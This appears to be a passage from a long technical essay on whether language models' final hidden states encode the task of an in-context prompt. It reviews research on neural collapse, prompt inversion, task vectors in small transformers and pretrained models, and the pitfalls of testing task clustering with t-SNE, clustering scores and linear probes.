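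A real model has thousands of dimensions and could keep a little task information in the multiple-choice states too. In the toy model, a shift from (0, 2) to (0.1, 2) on capital questions would make Paris about one and a half times as likely as euro, while the probability of A would only fall from 78.4% to 78.0%. The task could be inferred from the ratio of these two wrong answers' probabilities. Whether models leave such traces depends on how they are trained.

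### What training favours

Training rewards a model for the probability it gives to the actual next token, and several researchers have tried to derive the resulting arrangement of final states. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, start from a table of which tokens ever follow each context in the training data. In their analysis, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, however much the frequencies of those tokens differ. The frequencies survive in a separate, orthogonal component, which has to satisfy

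(w(a) − w(b)) · h = log(p(a) / p(b))

for any two tokens that can follow the context. (This is the equation from above without the normalisation, which their simplified model leaves out.) As training continues, the shared direction grows and comes to dominate. If this carries over to prompts with tasks, final states would group by the set of plausible answers. All multiple-choice questions would lie close together, and capital questions would form a group to the extent that similar text can continue with various city names.

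The theory assumes that the optimiser can place each context's state anywhere and that there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whereas a real language model has fewer dimensions than tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small transformers, including one with 128 dimensions, a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts from simplified children's stories. The states were arranged much as the theory predicted. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on the same table and finds that broader concepts correspond to its main axes of variation, so groups by meaning can emerge without meaning labels.

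Long prompts are a harder case, because almost every one is unique and has only one next token in the training data. A separate theory, for training with a single correct label per input, predicts neural collapse, in which the representations of all inputs with the same label converge to one point and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. Researchers first described this pattern in image classifiers in 2020. A collapsed classifier represents cars as no closer to trucks than to dogs. In the capitals task, full collapse would put states that predict "Rome" as far from those that predict "Paris" as from those that predict "yen", so the states would cluster by answer but not by task.

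Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, observed this in small transformers. One of their artificial languages has 800 inputs, each combining an identifying number, a shade of one of two colours and a variant of one of four shapes. The correct output is one of eight labels such as RED_CIRCLE, and nothing in the labels marks RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE as related. Early in training, the last-layer states nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. With enough capacity and training time, this structure faded and the states moved towards the collapsed arrangement, in which they depend only on the label.

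Language models go only part of the way. Wu and Papyan measured collapse in hundreds of them for *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) and found that it increases with model size and training, and correlates with generalisation. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, asked how much variation is left among contexts that share a next token. The study covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, run on Wikipedia text. Abrahao grouped the hidden states by the word that actually came next and split their total variance into three parts:

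| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens within one category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories of token | 4–12% | 28% |

The 79–91% shares come from layer L−1, one layer before the final hidden state, so they don't measure the final state itself. Another layer can still process whatever the state at L−1 contains. Abrahao repeated part of the analysis at the final layer, but reports only that a correlation between variance and information held there in three of four models.

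Even at the final layer, such a figure would not imply that states hold anything beyond the prediction. The word "the" may follow two contexts, one where the model gave it a probability of 90% and another where the model gave it 5%. The states must differ because the predicted distributions do. Finding information beyond the prediction would require comparing contexts with the same predicted distribution, and by the equivalence above, those have the same normalised state.

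Abrahao also proves a lower limit on the variation. Take two tokens a and b, such as "is" and "was", and let q be the probability of a given that the next token is one of the two. For q to depend on the context, the state has to move along w(a) − w(b). The required amount is

variance of (w(a) − w(b)) · n ≥ 16 · q̄ · (1 − q̄) · I

where q̄ is the average of q, and I is the information that the context gives about the choice. This can be checked from the logits alone, so it does apply to the final state. In four models, all 286 pairs of tokens met the bound, and the median variance was 21 times the minimum. The complete collapse of a whole category to one point is thus impossible as long as context helps to choose between its words. By the same reasoning, a final state has to reflect the task wherever the task changes the relative probability of two tokens.

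The two 2026 studies differ on what happens late in training. In the artificial languages, grouping by meaning kept weakening. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to around 6%, then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The Pythia results are probably the better guide because those models were trained on real text, though Abrahao's categories are groups of next tokens rather than tasks.

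### Recovering the prompt

Work on recovering prompts suggests that the final state encodes more than an answer and some runners-up. Morris and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a single next-token distribution. On held-out instructions for Llama 2 7B, it recovered 27% of the prompts exactly and scored 78 out of 100 on token-level F1, a measure of word overlap between the original and the reconstruction.

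Nazir and colleagues repeated this with a compressed input, the log-ratios of slightly more than d randomly chosen tokens, and again recovered 27% of prompts exactly. By their theorem, these log-ratios carry the same information as the final hidden state, so the experiment in effect recovered prompts from that state. Since the prompts were instructions, the state must often have contained a good deal about the task, at least in a form that a trained network with 222 million parameters could decode. Exact recovery was much lower on prompts from other sources, at 9% for requests to write code and 4% for a set of conversations. For the chat version of Llama 2, using distributions from many successive generation steps raised exact recovery from 24% to 51%. A plausible reason is that some parts of a prompt become easy to read only once they affect a later word.

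In principle, the final hidden state identifies the prompt completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely have different final states at the last position. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. Some weights always separate the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Random initialisation therefore avoids that measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

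Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Their algorithm can reconstruct prompts exactly, but it needs the hidden states at every position and recovers one token at a time. They leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last position. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that all language models are invertible on real inputs, but that this does not mean anyone can find the inverse in practice.

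Injectivity means that, unlike in the toy example, two multiple-choice prompts on different topics would never have exactly the same final state in a real model. Their states could still be extremely close, because the theorem holds even if they differ only in the sixth decimal place.

For the same reason, recoverable information need not form clusters. A model could, for example, represent 1,000 prompts by the numbers 0.000 to 0.999, with an even last digit for capital questions and an odd one for currency questions. Anyone who knew the code could name the task without error. But the nearest neighbours of every capital question would be currency questions, the two means would be 0.499 and 0.500, and neither a plot nor a linear probe would separate the tasks.

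A linear probe can recover information perfectly even when the states don't form clusters. Suppose two tasks differ by exactly 2 in one coordinate, while 1,000 other coordinates vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses only the first coordinate always identifies the task. But the typical distance between two prompts is 44.7 if they share a task and 44.8 if they don't, so a method that groups states by distance would have almost no information to separate the tasks.

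## How does the state at the last position change with depth?

A state from the middle layers can transfer a task to a new query, while the final-layer state at the same position only determines a prediction, so the task information has to change form somewhere in between. This change is hard to trace in a large language model because nobody knows exactly which tasks the model has learned or how confident it should be in each one after a few examples. For *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate both.

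### Sequences with a hidden task

In the simplest setting, a task is a loaded die. The researchers draw the face probabilities of three dice at random and produce each training sequence by rolling one of them repeatedly. The model gets only the rolls, so it has to infer which die produced them to predict the next roll well. In a second setting, a task is a Markov chain on six tokens, defined by a table of next-token probabilities for each current token. A third setting uses linear regression, where hidden weights relate numerical inputs to outputs. The dice and Markov models have six layers and hidden states with 128 entries, and the regression model has 16 layers.

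Each position counts as the last position of the sequence up to that point. Most of the measurements come from late in a sequence, where the context is long enough to identify the task.

At a given layer, Yan and colleagues define the task vector of task k as a centred class mean:

θ(k) = (average state on sequences from task k) − (average state on all sequences)

Strictly, the task vector is the limit of this difference as the sequences get longer. Subtracting the overall average removes whatever the tasks have in common, and makes the three task vectors sum to zero. The researchers then propose that a late state is a sum of three parts:

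h ≈ μ + θ(task) + ν(current token)

Here μ is the overall average and ν(a) is the corresponding offset for the current token a. If the equation holds, switching from one Markov chain to another moves the state by the same amount whatever the current token is.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Early in a sequence, several tasks are still possible. Suppose each task corresponds to one of three dice. Die A shows a six half the time, and dice B and C each show one a quarter of the time. If the dice start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives them posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 after one six. These become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 after a second six, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after a third.

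For these early positions, the model of the state replaces the single task vector with a weighted mixture:

h ≈ μ + β(1)·θ(1) + β(2)·θ(2) + β(3)·θ(3) + ν(current token)

The weights β are at least zero and sum to one. The three task vectors are the corners of a triangle. The state starts near the centre, where the weights are equal and their effects cancel out, and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

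The weights that best fit the hidden states closely follow the posterior. In the fourth layer of the Markov model, they accounted for 98% of its variance, compared with 16% when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors. Sequences also clustered by task in this layer. When Yan and colleagues removed the effect of the current token and ran a standard clustering algorithm without task labels, every cluster contained sequences from only one task.

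The later layers use these weights. The researchers replaced them with randomly chosen values, left the rest of the state unchanged, and compared the output with the ideal prediction for the new weights. The average KL divergence was 0.23 without the intervention and 0.06 with it. Moving the state all the way to the corner of the likeliest task gave a divergence of 0.09, so the later layers respond to the mixture of tasks and not only to the likeliest one. Assigning the corners to the wrong tasks gave 0.20.

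### Mixing the task into the prediction

With these weights in place, the remaining layers of the Markov model have a fairly specific job. For current token s, the best prediction for next token b is

q(b) = α(1)·P₁(s, b) + α(2)·P₂(s, b) + α(3)·P₃(s, b)

where α(k) is the posterior probability of task k and Pₖ is its table. A model can look up row s in each table, mix the rows by weight and take the logarithm, which the softmax at the end undoes. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer layers are enough for this under certain conditions, although the proof does not show that trained models do it this way.

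The table below gives two measurements of the state at the last position for each layer. "Unexplained" is the share of variance that remains among states with the same task and current token. "Interaction" is the share of the differences between task–token averages that no sum of a task vector and a token vector can reproduce.

| Layer | Markov, unexplained | Markov, interaction | Dice, unexplained | Dice, interaction |
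|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 6 (last) | 0.5% | 51.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In the Markov model, the simple sum no longer holds in the last two layers. But the task and the current token together still account for 99.5% of the variance in the final state, so the model has combined the two rather than erasing the task.

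In an extreme case, such a combination can reduce task vectors to zero. Suppose there are two tasks on the tokens A and B. In the "repeat" task, the next token is the same as the current one, and in the "switch" task it is the other one. Suppose also that the final state is +1 if the model predicts A and −1 if it predicts B. On "repeat" sequences, the state is +1 after A and −1 after B, and on "switch" sequences it is the reverse. If A and B are equally frequent, the state averages zero on each task, so both task vectors are zero and no probe on the state alone can do better than chance. However, the state and the current token together always determine the task.

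The Markov model is less extreme, but its final states are close to what encoding the prediction alone would produce. Because the researchers drew every row of every table independently, the 18 combinations of three tasks and six tokens have 18 unrelated predictions. If the states encoded only those predictions, on average 2/17 of the differences between them would be due to task, 5/17 to token, and 10/17 (59%) to the interaction between task and token. The measured interaction share is 51%.

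Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting each state from the task, the current token and the model's six output logits. For each of the three, they report a partial R², which is the fraction it explains of the variance that the other two leave unexplained. For the logits, this rises from about 0.04 in the first two layers to 0.36 in the third and 0.86 in the last. For the task, it is at most 0.05 in the first two layers, peaks at about 0.70 in the third and fourth, and falls to 0.42 in the last. The 0.86 is a share of the variance that the task and token leave unexplained, not of the whole state, although they write in an appendix that the prediction makes up 86% of the state.

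The 0.42 for the task reflects information beyond the logits and the current token. Because the vocabulary has only six tokens, the differences between the rows of the unembedding matrix span at most five of the 128 dimensions, so the state can vary in many directions without changing the prediction. The extra task information may be left over from the middle layers because no later layer cancelled it. In a language model with a large vocabulary, the logits would normally determine the whole normalised state, so the task would explain nothing further.

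The sum persists in the dice model because the next roll depends on the die but not on the current roll, so the ideal prediction depends only on the task. Final states can therefore separate neatly by die, but they separate just as well by predicted distribution, and there is no way to tell which of the two they encode. In the regression model, where the prediction depends on both the weights and the current input, the interaction share grows from under 0.1% in the fifth layer to 12% in the fifteenth.

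### New tasks and long histories

A task vector is an average over sequences from a known task, so it is not obvious what happens with a task the model has never met. To find out, Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks plus up to 1,024 rare ones, which together supplied 10% of the sequences. With many rare tasks, there is too little data to memorise each one, and the models learn to count instead. For a Markov chain, the counting rule estimates the probability of token b after token a as

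(N(a→b) + 1) / (N(a) + 6)

where N(a→b) is how often b has followed a so far, and N(a) is how often any token has followed a. This works even for chains that were absent from training.

In the middle layers, the states on new tasks lie almost at right angles to the plane of the three common task vectors. That alone is weak evidence, because random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles too. The researchers suppressed different directions and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. In layers 3 to 5 of the Markov model, suppressing the task plane removed 132% of the benefit on common tasks (more than 100% because the intervention subtracts more than the whole component) but only 13% on new ones. Suppressing six other directions removed 2% of the benefit on common tasks and nearly 100% on new ones.

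This separation disappears in the last layer. Suppressing the six directions there removes 113% of the benefit on common tasks and about 65% on new ones, presumably because retrieval and counting feed into the same six logits. Retrieval and counting also share much of their computation in the early layers, so the separation is confined to the middle of the network. Researchers have seen three comparable phases in a vision-language model.

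With some data, the hidden state does not become a compact summary of the task at any depth. In another experiment, each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, which the researchers scatter one at a time among irrelevant tokens. The exact sequence of brackets so far leaves only 2 to 4% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, while the number of brackets still open, which would be a natural summary, leaves 58 to 84%, depending on the layer. After seven brackets there are 35 possible sequences, and a probe on a two-dimensional projection of the final layer identified the correct one 98.6% of the time.

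These final states form clear clusters, but each cluster corresponds to a history and can contain several tasks that have begun in the same way. Keeping the history is sensible here because, unlike a count, it shows exactly which strings are still possible. Yan and colleagues find that the trouble comes when there is no fixed limit on how far back the next token's dependence reaches. When the next token depends on up to ten recent tokens, the current token alone explains little of the variance, but the task and those recent tokens together again explain most of it.

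### The middle peak in pretrained models

The same researchers looked for this geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of Todd's word tasks, including antonyms and English to French, with 20 examples per prompt. They took the state at the colon after the query word, which the paper describes as the second-to-last token of the prompt. At every layer, they measured the share of the state's variation that lies in the space of the task vectors.

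This share rose through the early layers, peaked at 41 to 71% of the model's depth, and fell towards the output. The peaks ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. In 11 models, the share stayed close to zero for prompts with unnatural rules, such as giving the first letter of a word or spelling an answer backwards. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, the only multimodal model in the set. Its share peaked at 0.70, but at the same layer it was 0.41 for unnatural rules and 0.38 for ordinary prose without any task, so much of its apparent task signal was common to all text. Yan and colleagues do not try to explain this exception.

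At the best layer, the largest weight in a mixture of five task vectors identified the task perfectly in all 12 models, including Gemma. Accuracy was near chance with one example in the prompt, but at least 97% with four. The task may still be readable near the output despite the fall there, since a small share of the variance can be enough to identify it. The researchers tested identification only at the best layer.

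The task could also be read from the state in models that performed it poorly. Llama-3.1-8B had a median accuracy of only 17% over the 12 tasks. This is surprisingly low, since Yang, Cho and colleagues measured nearly 80% for the same model on seven datasets that include capitals and antonyms. The prompt format or the scoring of first tokens may partly explain the difference.

Another experiment does include the final hidden state of a language model. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions of the form "would you say this?", answered "Yes" or "No" as one of five personas, such as agreeableness or psychopathy, would answer them, followed by one unanswered question. Yan and colleagues subtracted the average over the five personas from each state at the last position. In layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the states for new questions under the psychopathy persona all moved towards the same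 point. In layer 32, the last layer, they split into two groups according to the upcoming answer.

The persona was still visible in the last layer, where the correct one had a weight of about 0.7 and each of the others had 0.07 to 0.08. A single yes-or-no direction could hardly distinguish five personas, so these final states seem to contain more than the answer. If so, the extra information must affect the probabilities, perhaps those of tokens other than "Yes" and "No". Without the subtraction, though, the states might group mainly by question or by answer.

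Middle layers also have a more general advantage. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the states of each layer as text embeddings for 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway up. Each embedding represents a whole text, so these figures don't measure the last position specifically.

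Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective. In support, they found that an image transformer trained to predict the next patch peaked in its middle layers, whereas four trained with other objectives improved up to the last layer. But they report that the middle layers also do best in BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. Next-token prediction is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

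### When the answer takes over

None of these profiles shows when the last position begins to control the answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, studied this with calendar questions, such as which month is two months from March, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared two interventions at each layer:

- At the input month, they added the difference between the average states for two months, for example April minus March.
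- At the last position, they averaged the states over all prompts that the model answers with "May" and over all those it answers with "June", and added the difference.

The first intervention worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and the second in the last third, with a sharp crossover. Questions about weekdays and clock times gave the same pattern. As expected, a push towards "June" works near the top, but the same kind of push has little effect lower down, which suggests that the last position does not yet hold the answer in a form that the model can use. Because all of the calendar prompts share one task, the experiment shows at what depth the answer appears but little about what happens to the task.

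Haim and McNamee also compared states on a thousand Wikipedia passages, all ending in a full stop. At the last position, the distance between two states matched the difference between their predictions more closely with depth. Three tokens earlier, where the tokens differ between passages, the angle between states came to match the difference between predictions, but only in the late phase. Ordinary distance did not, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

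In the interventions, changing only the direction of the last-position state remained effective in the late layers, while changing only its length did almost nothing. The paper compares length to a temperature setting that makes the predicted distribution sharper or flatter, but its formula leaves out the final normalisation, which removes the length of the final state. A plot or clustering method that uses raw distances between final states may therefore pick up differences in length that the readout discards.

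### How a task vector turns towards the answers

The trained vectors of Yang, Cho and colleagues give a closer view of the route from task to answer. As described earlier, a vector inserted at an early layer gradually turns towards the label words. To describe the turn, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews with and without a vector θ at layer l and fitted a single matrix M to the difference at the top:

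(final state with θ) − (final state without θ) ≈ θ · M

The layers in between contain many non-linear steps, so one matrix might not have been enough. To test M, they used it to calculate which vector at layer l should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, this calculated vector worked about as well as the trained one. They fitted M to slightly altered copies of one vector on one dataset, so the result is best read as a local approximation.

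Any square matrix can be written as a rotation (possibly including a reflection) followed by a stretch. Applying only the rotation to the early vectors made them point much more towards the label words, and the highest-scoring tokens changed from unrelated to the task to related. The rotation became smaller as vectors were inserted at later layers, until nearly all that remained was the stretch.

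Attention heads cause much of this change. Yang, Cho and colleagues scored every head above the insertion layer by its estimated influence on the correct answer when the vector was present. Disabling the top 10% reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%. Many of the top heads were just above the insertion layer, and a second group was in the final layers.

The rotation alone cannot explain how the model chooses between "positive" and "negative", because that choice depends on the review. In the Markov model's terms, rotating a task vector can give the set of possible answers, but the interaction between task and input must determine which one is chosen.

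Trained vectors may already reflect the answer set in the middle layers. At that depth, vectors for different tasks were mostly dissimilar, except those for SNLI and RTE, two datasets that share the labels "true" and "false". Yang, Cho and colleagues attribute the similarity to the labels. But the task in both datasets is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a shared rule would explain the similarity just as well.

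### The last layers

Yan and colleagues leave open how the last layers re-encode the task, and their results are mixed. Besides the loss of a separate task direction mentioned earlier, they report that task vectors from the last layers of the Markov and regression models fail the tests that middle-layer vectors pass. But in their plots for all three small models, the mixture weights follow the posterior more closely in the final layer than in the middle.

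The two findings are compatible if the average state still differs between tasks but most of the remaining variation no longer fits the simple sum. In the last layer of the Markov model, the mixture equation explains only about 52% of the variance. The final state may then work well for identifying the task, but it is a poor source for a vector to move into another context.

It is not known whether language models go through the same change. Measuring the interaction share in their final states would test this, but Yan and colleagues did not do so because it would require reliable estimates over a large number of real tokens. Their word tasks are also poorly suited to this measurement because the queries change along with the task. Separating the effect of the task from that of the query would require using the same query under several tasks, such as "big" in separate prompts with examples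 of antonyms, French translations and Spanish translations.

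## How can one test whether hidden states cluster by task?

A t-SNE plot, like the one Hendel and colleagues made of their task vectors, can exaggerate the gaps between clusters because of how the algorithm handles distances.

### How t-SNE makes a plot

Given n hidden states x₁ to xₙ, t-SNE first turns the distances from each state into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k except i

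States close to state i get high probabilities, and distant states get probabilities near zero. The algorithm sets the width σᵢ separately for each state, so that the entropy of the probabilities, in bits, equals log₂ of the perplexity, a number the user chooses. A distribution spread evenly over 30 neighbours has a perplexity of 30, so the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that get a substantial probability. The algorithm then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into one value, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

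The points y₁ to yₙ in the two-dimensional plot have similarities of their own:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

Gradient descent moves the points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities, Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Placing close neighbours far apart increases the divergence a lot because their pᵢⱼ is large, while the exact distance between two remote groups hardly affects it. The descent can also stop at different local minima, so two runs on the same states can give different pictures.

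### What the plot can hide or exaggerate

Because σᵢ adapts to the local density, t-SNE expands tight clusters and shrinks loose ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and the clusters appeared about the same size. In another example, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, but all the clusters looked equidistant at low perplexities. They also plotted 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters, and the points formed dramatic clumps at perplexity 2. They advise comparing plots at several perplexities.

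The gaps between clusters matter most here, and they can mislead at any perplexity. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) starts from the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged, because the numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the squared distance between two states is 1 if they share a task and 4 if they don't. States from different tasks are then twice as far apart as states from the same task. Adding 96 gives squared distances of 97 and 100, so states from different tasks are now only 1.5% further apart than states from the same task. Both datasets have identical probabilities, and therefore the same possible plots.

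Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has "impostor" datasets with arbitrarily weak cluster separation, whose t-SNE plots are indistinguishable from the original's. They built one for a dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours. A gap in the plot may thus reflect a real difference in which points are neighbours, but it is weak evidence of how large that difference is. The problem is especially relevant to hidden states with thousands of entries, since distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal.

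A plot without gaps is also weak evidence that there are no clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives counter-examples in which t-SNE fails to show existing clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. This point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot.

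Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers, 75 of which used t-SNE. They judge t-SNE suitable for finding clusters, but not for assessing how well labelled classes separate. By that judgement, a t-SNE plot of hidden states coloured by task is not a suitable test of whether the tasks separate. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, recommend using such plots to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses separately, without further analysis of the two-dimensional points. They also suggest colouring the same plot by other information about the samples, which for hidden states could be the template, the dataset or the prompt length.

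### Measures in the full space

Several measures use the hidden states themselves. Each needs a distance d(i, j), usually the ordinary Euclidean one, or a classifier.

**Within-task and between-task distance.** Let W be the average of d(i, j) over all pairs of states with the same task, and B the average over all pairs with different tasks. If states group by task, B / W is above 1.

**Silhouette score.** For state i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other states of its own task. Let b(i) be its average distance to the states of another task, taking whichever task gives the lowest average. The score is

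s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the silhouette of the whole dataset is the average over all states. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the tasks are barely separated.

**Nearest-neighbour task accuracy.** In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) take 100 prompts per task and predict the task of each hidden state by majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours. The score is the fraction of states whose task is predicted correctly. It depends only on the order of the distances, so it doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are.

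**Agreement with k-means.** The k-means algorithm places k centres among the states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. It never uses the task labels. The adjusted Rand index then compares its clusters with the tasks:

ARI = (R − E) / (M − E)

Here R is the number of pairs of states that share both a cluster and a task. E is the value of R expected by chance for clusters and tasks of these sizes, and M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a task. The score is 1 when the clusters match the tasks perfectly and about 0 when they match only as well as chance.

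**Linear-probe accuracy.** A linear probe predicts the task of a hidden state h as softmax(A · h + b), where the matrix A and the vector b are learned from labelled states. Only accuracy on new states counts, because with 4,096 entries per state, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 states.

All of these scores depend on which tasks a researcher compares. Separating the hidden states for logical AND from those for OR is much stronger evidence of task information than separating AND from French translation. Han and colleagues point out that their measure is meaningful only if the tasks are similar enough to be confused with one another. One of their task sets has six logical operations, such as AND and XOR, on pairs of five-digit binary numbers. They also include a null class, in which the answers are random digits, to identify tasks that the model does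 not recognise.

### A perfect probe without clusters

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. A model answers questions about the capitals and currencies of four countries, and its hidden states have two entries. The first entry is 0, 10, 20 or 30, depending on the country. The second is 0 for capital questions and 1 for currency questions. The table gives the scores for the eight states, before and after dividing each entry by its standard deviation.

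| Measure | Original states | Rescaled states |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance within a task (W) | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| Average distance between tasks (B) | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Silhouette | −0.23 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy (one neighbour) | 0% | 100% |
| k-means agreement (ARI, two clusters) | −0.17 | 1 |
| Linear probe, tested on a country left out of training | 100% | 100% |

The probe only has to check whether the second entry is above 0.5. But that entry accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and the distances mostly reflect the country. The nearest neighbour of each capital state is the currency state for the same country, so the neighbour vote is always wrong. With two clusters, k-means puts the countries at 0 and 10 in one cluster and those at 20 and 30 in the other.

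Rescaling adds no information about the tasks, yet it reverses the result of every clustering measure. De Bodt and colleagues warn that changing the unit of one measurement from metres to millimetres has the same effect. The claim that the states cluster by task is therefore incomplete without the scale and the distance used. A probe with no penalty on its weights, by contrast, can adapt to the new scale. For final hidden states, a natural choice is to apply the final normalisation before measuring clustering.

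Cosine similarity, a common alternative to distance, has a similar weakness. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Take a capital state (50, 3) and a currency state (50, −3), where the first entry is 50 for every prompt. Their similarity is

(50 · 50 − 3 · 3) / (50² + 3²) = 2,491 / 2,509 = 0.993

which suggests that the two tasks are almost identical. Subtracting the average state, (50, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), with a similarity of −1. A few large entries can thus make all hidden states look alike. Subtracting the average helps if those entries are constant. If they vary a lot from prompt to prompt, they still dominate afterwards, and only rescaling reduces their influence.

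### Control tasks for probes

A probe may succeed because it has learned the labels from something unrelated to them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this with ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag, one of 45, and kept it in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

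selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. Comparing probe accuracy on a transformer's middle and final layers could mislead in the same way if the query word is easier to recognise in one of them.

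*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what control tasks measure. A probe based on prompting reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the hidden state may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. This seems right, because a state that identifies the word has enough information to predict any labelling of words, so a high control score doesn't come from the probe alone.

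High selectivity can also mislead. Suppose all capital prompts use arrows and all currency prompts use colons. A probe that detects the colon would identify the task perfectly and do badly on labels assigned at random to countries, which would make it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property being probed, but this probe would have learned only to detect punctuation.

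A better control keeps the suspected shortcut available. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this control in all 50 cases. On average, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one was higher than the control's by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

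For tasks, the equivalent is to shuffle the task labels among prompts with the same template. In the example with arrows and colons, each template contains only one task, so shuffling changes nothing. The control probe then performs as well as the real one, and selectivity is zero.

Testing the probe on templates absent from its training data is a more direct check. One can train it on capital and currency prompts in four templates, test it on a fifth, and repeat until each template has been held out once. A random split of the prompts is not enough, because it puts every template in both the training and test sets. Without a probe, one can apply the same idea by calculating W and B only from pairs with different templates, or by excluding neighbours that share a template.

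### What else can produce a task cluster

Templates are only one of several confounds, meaning properties that vary along with the task and can produce clusters on their own.

| Confound | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Template | One task has arrows, the other has full questions | Use every template for every task |
| Input vocabulary | One task is about countries, the other about adjectives | Give both tasks the same queries |
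| Output space | The next token is a city in one task and a currency in the other | Let both tasks share a set of answers |
| Dataset | One task uses film reviews, the other uses news | Use several datasets for every task |
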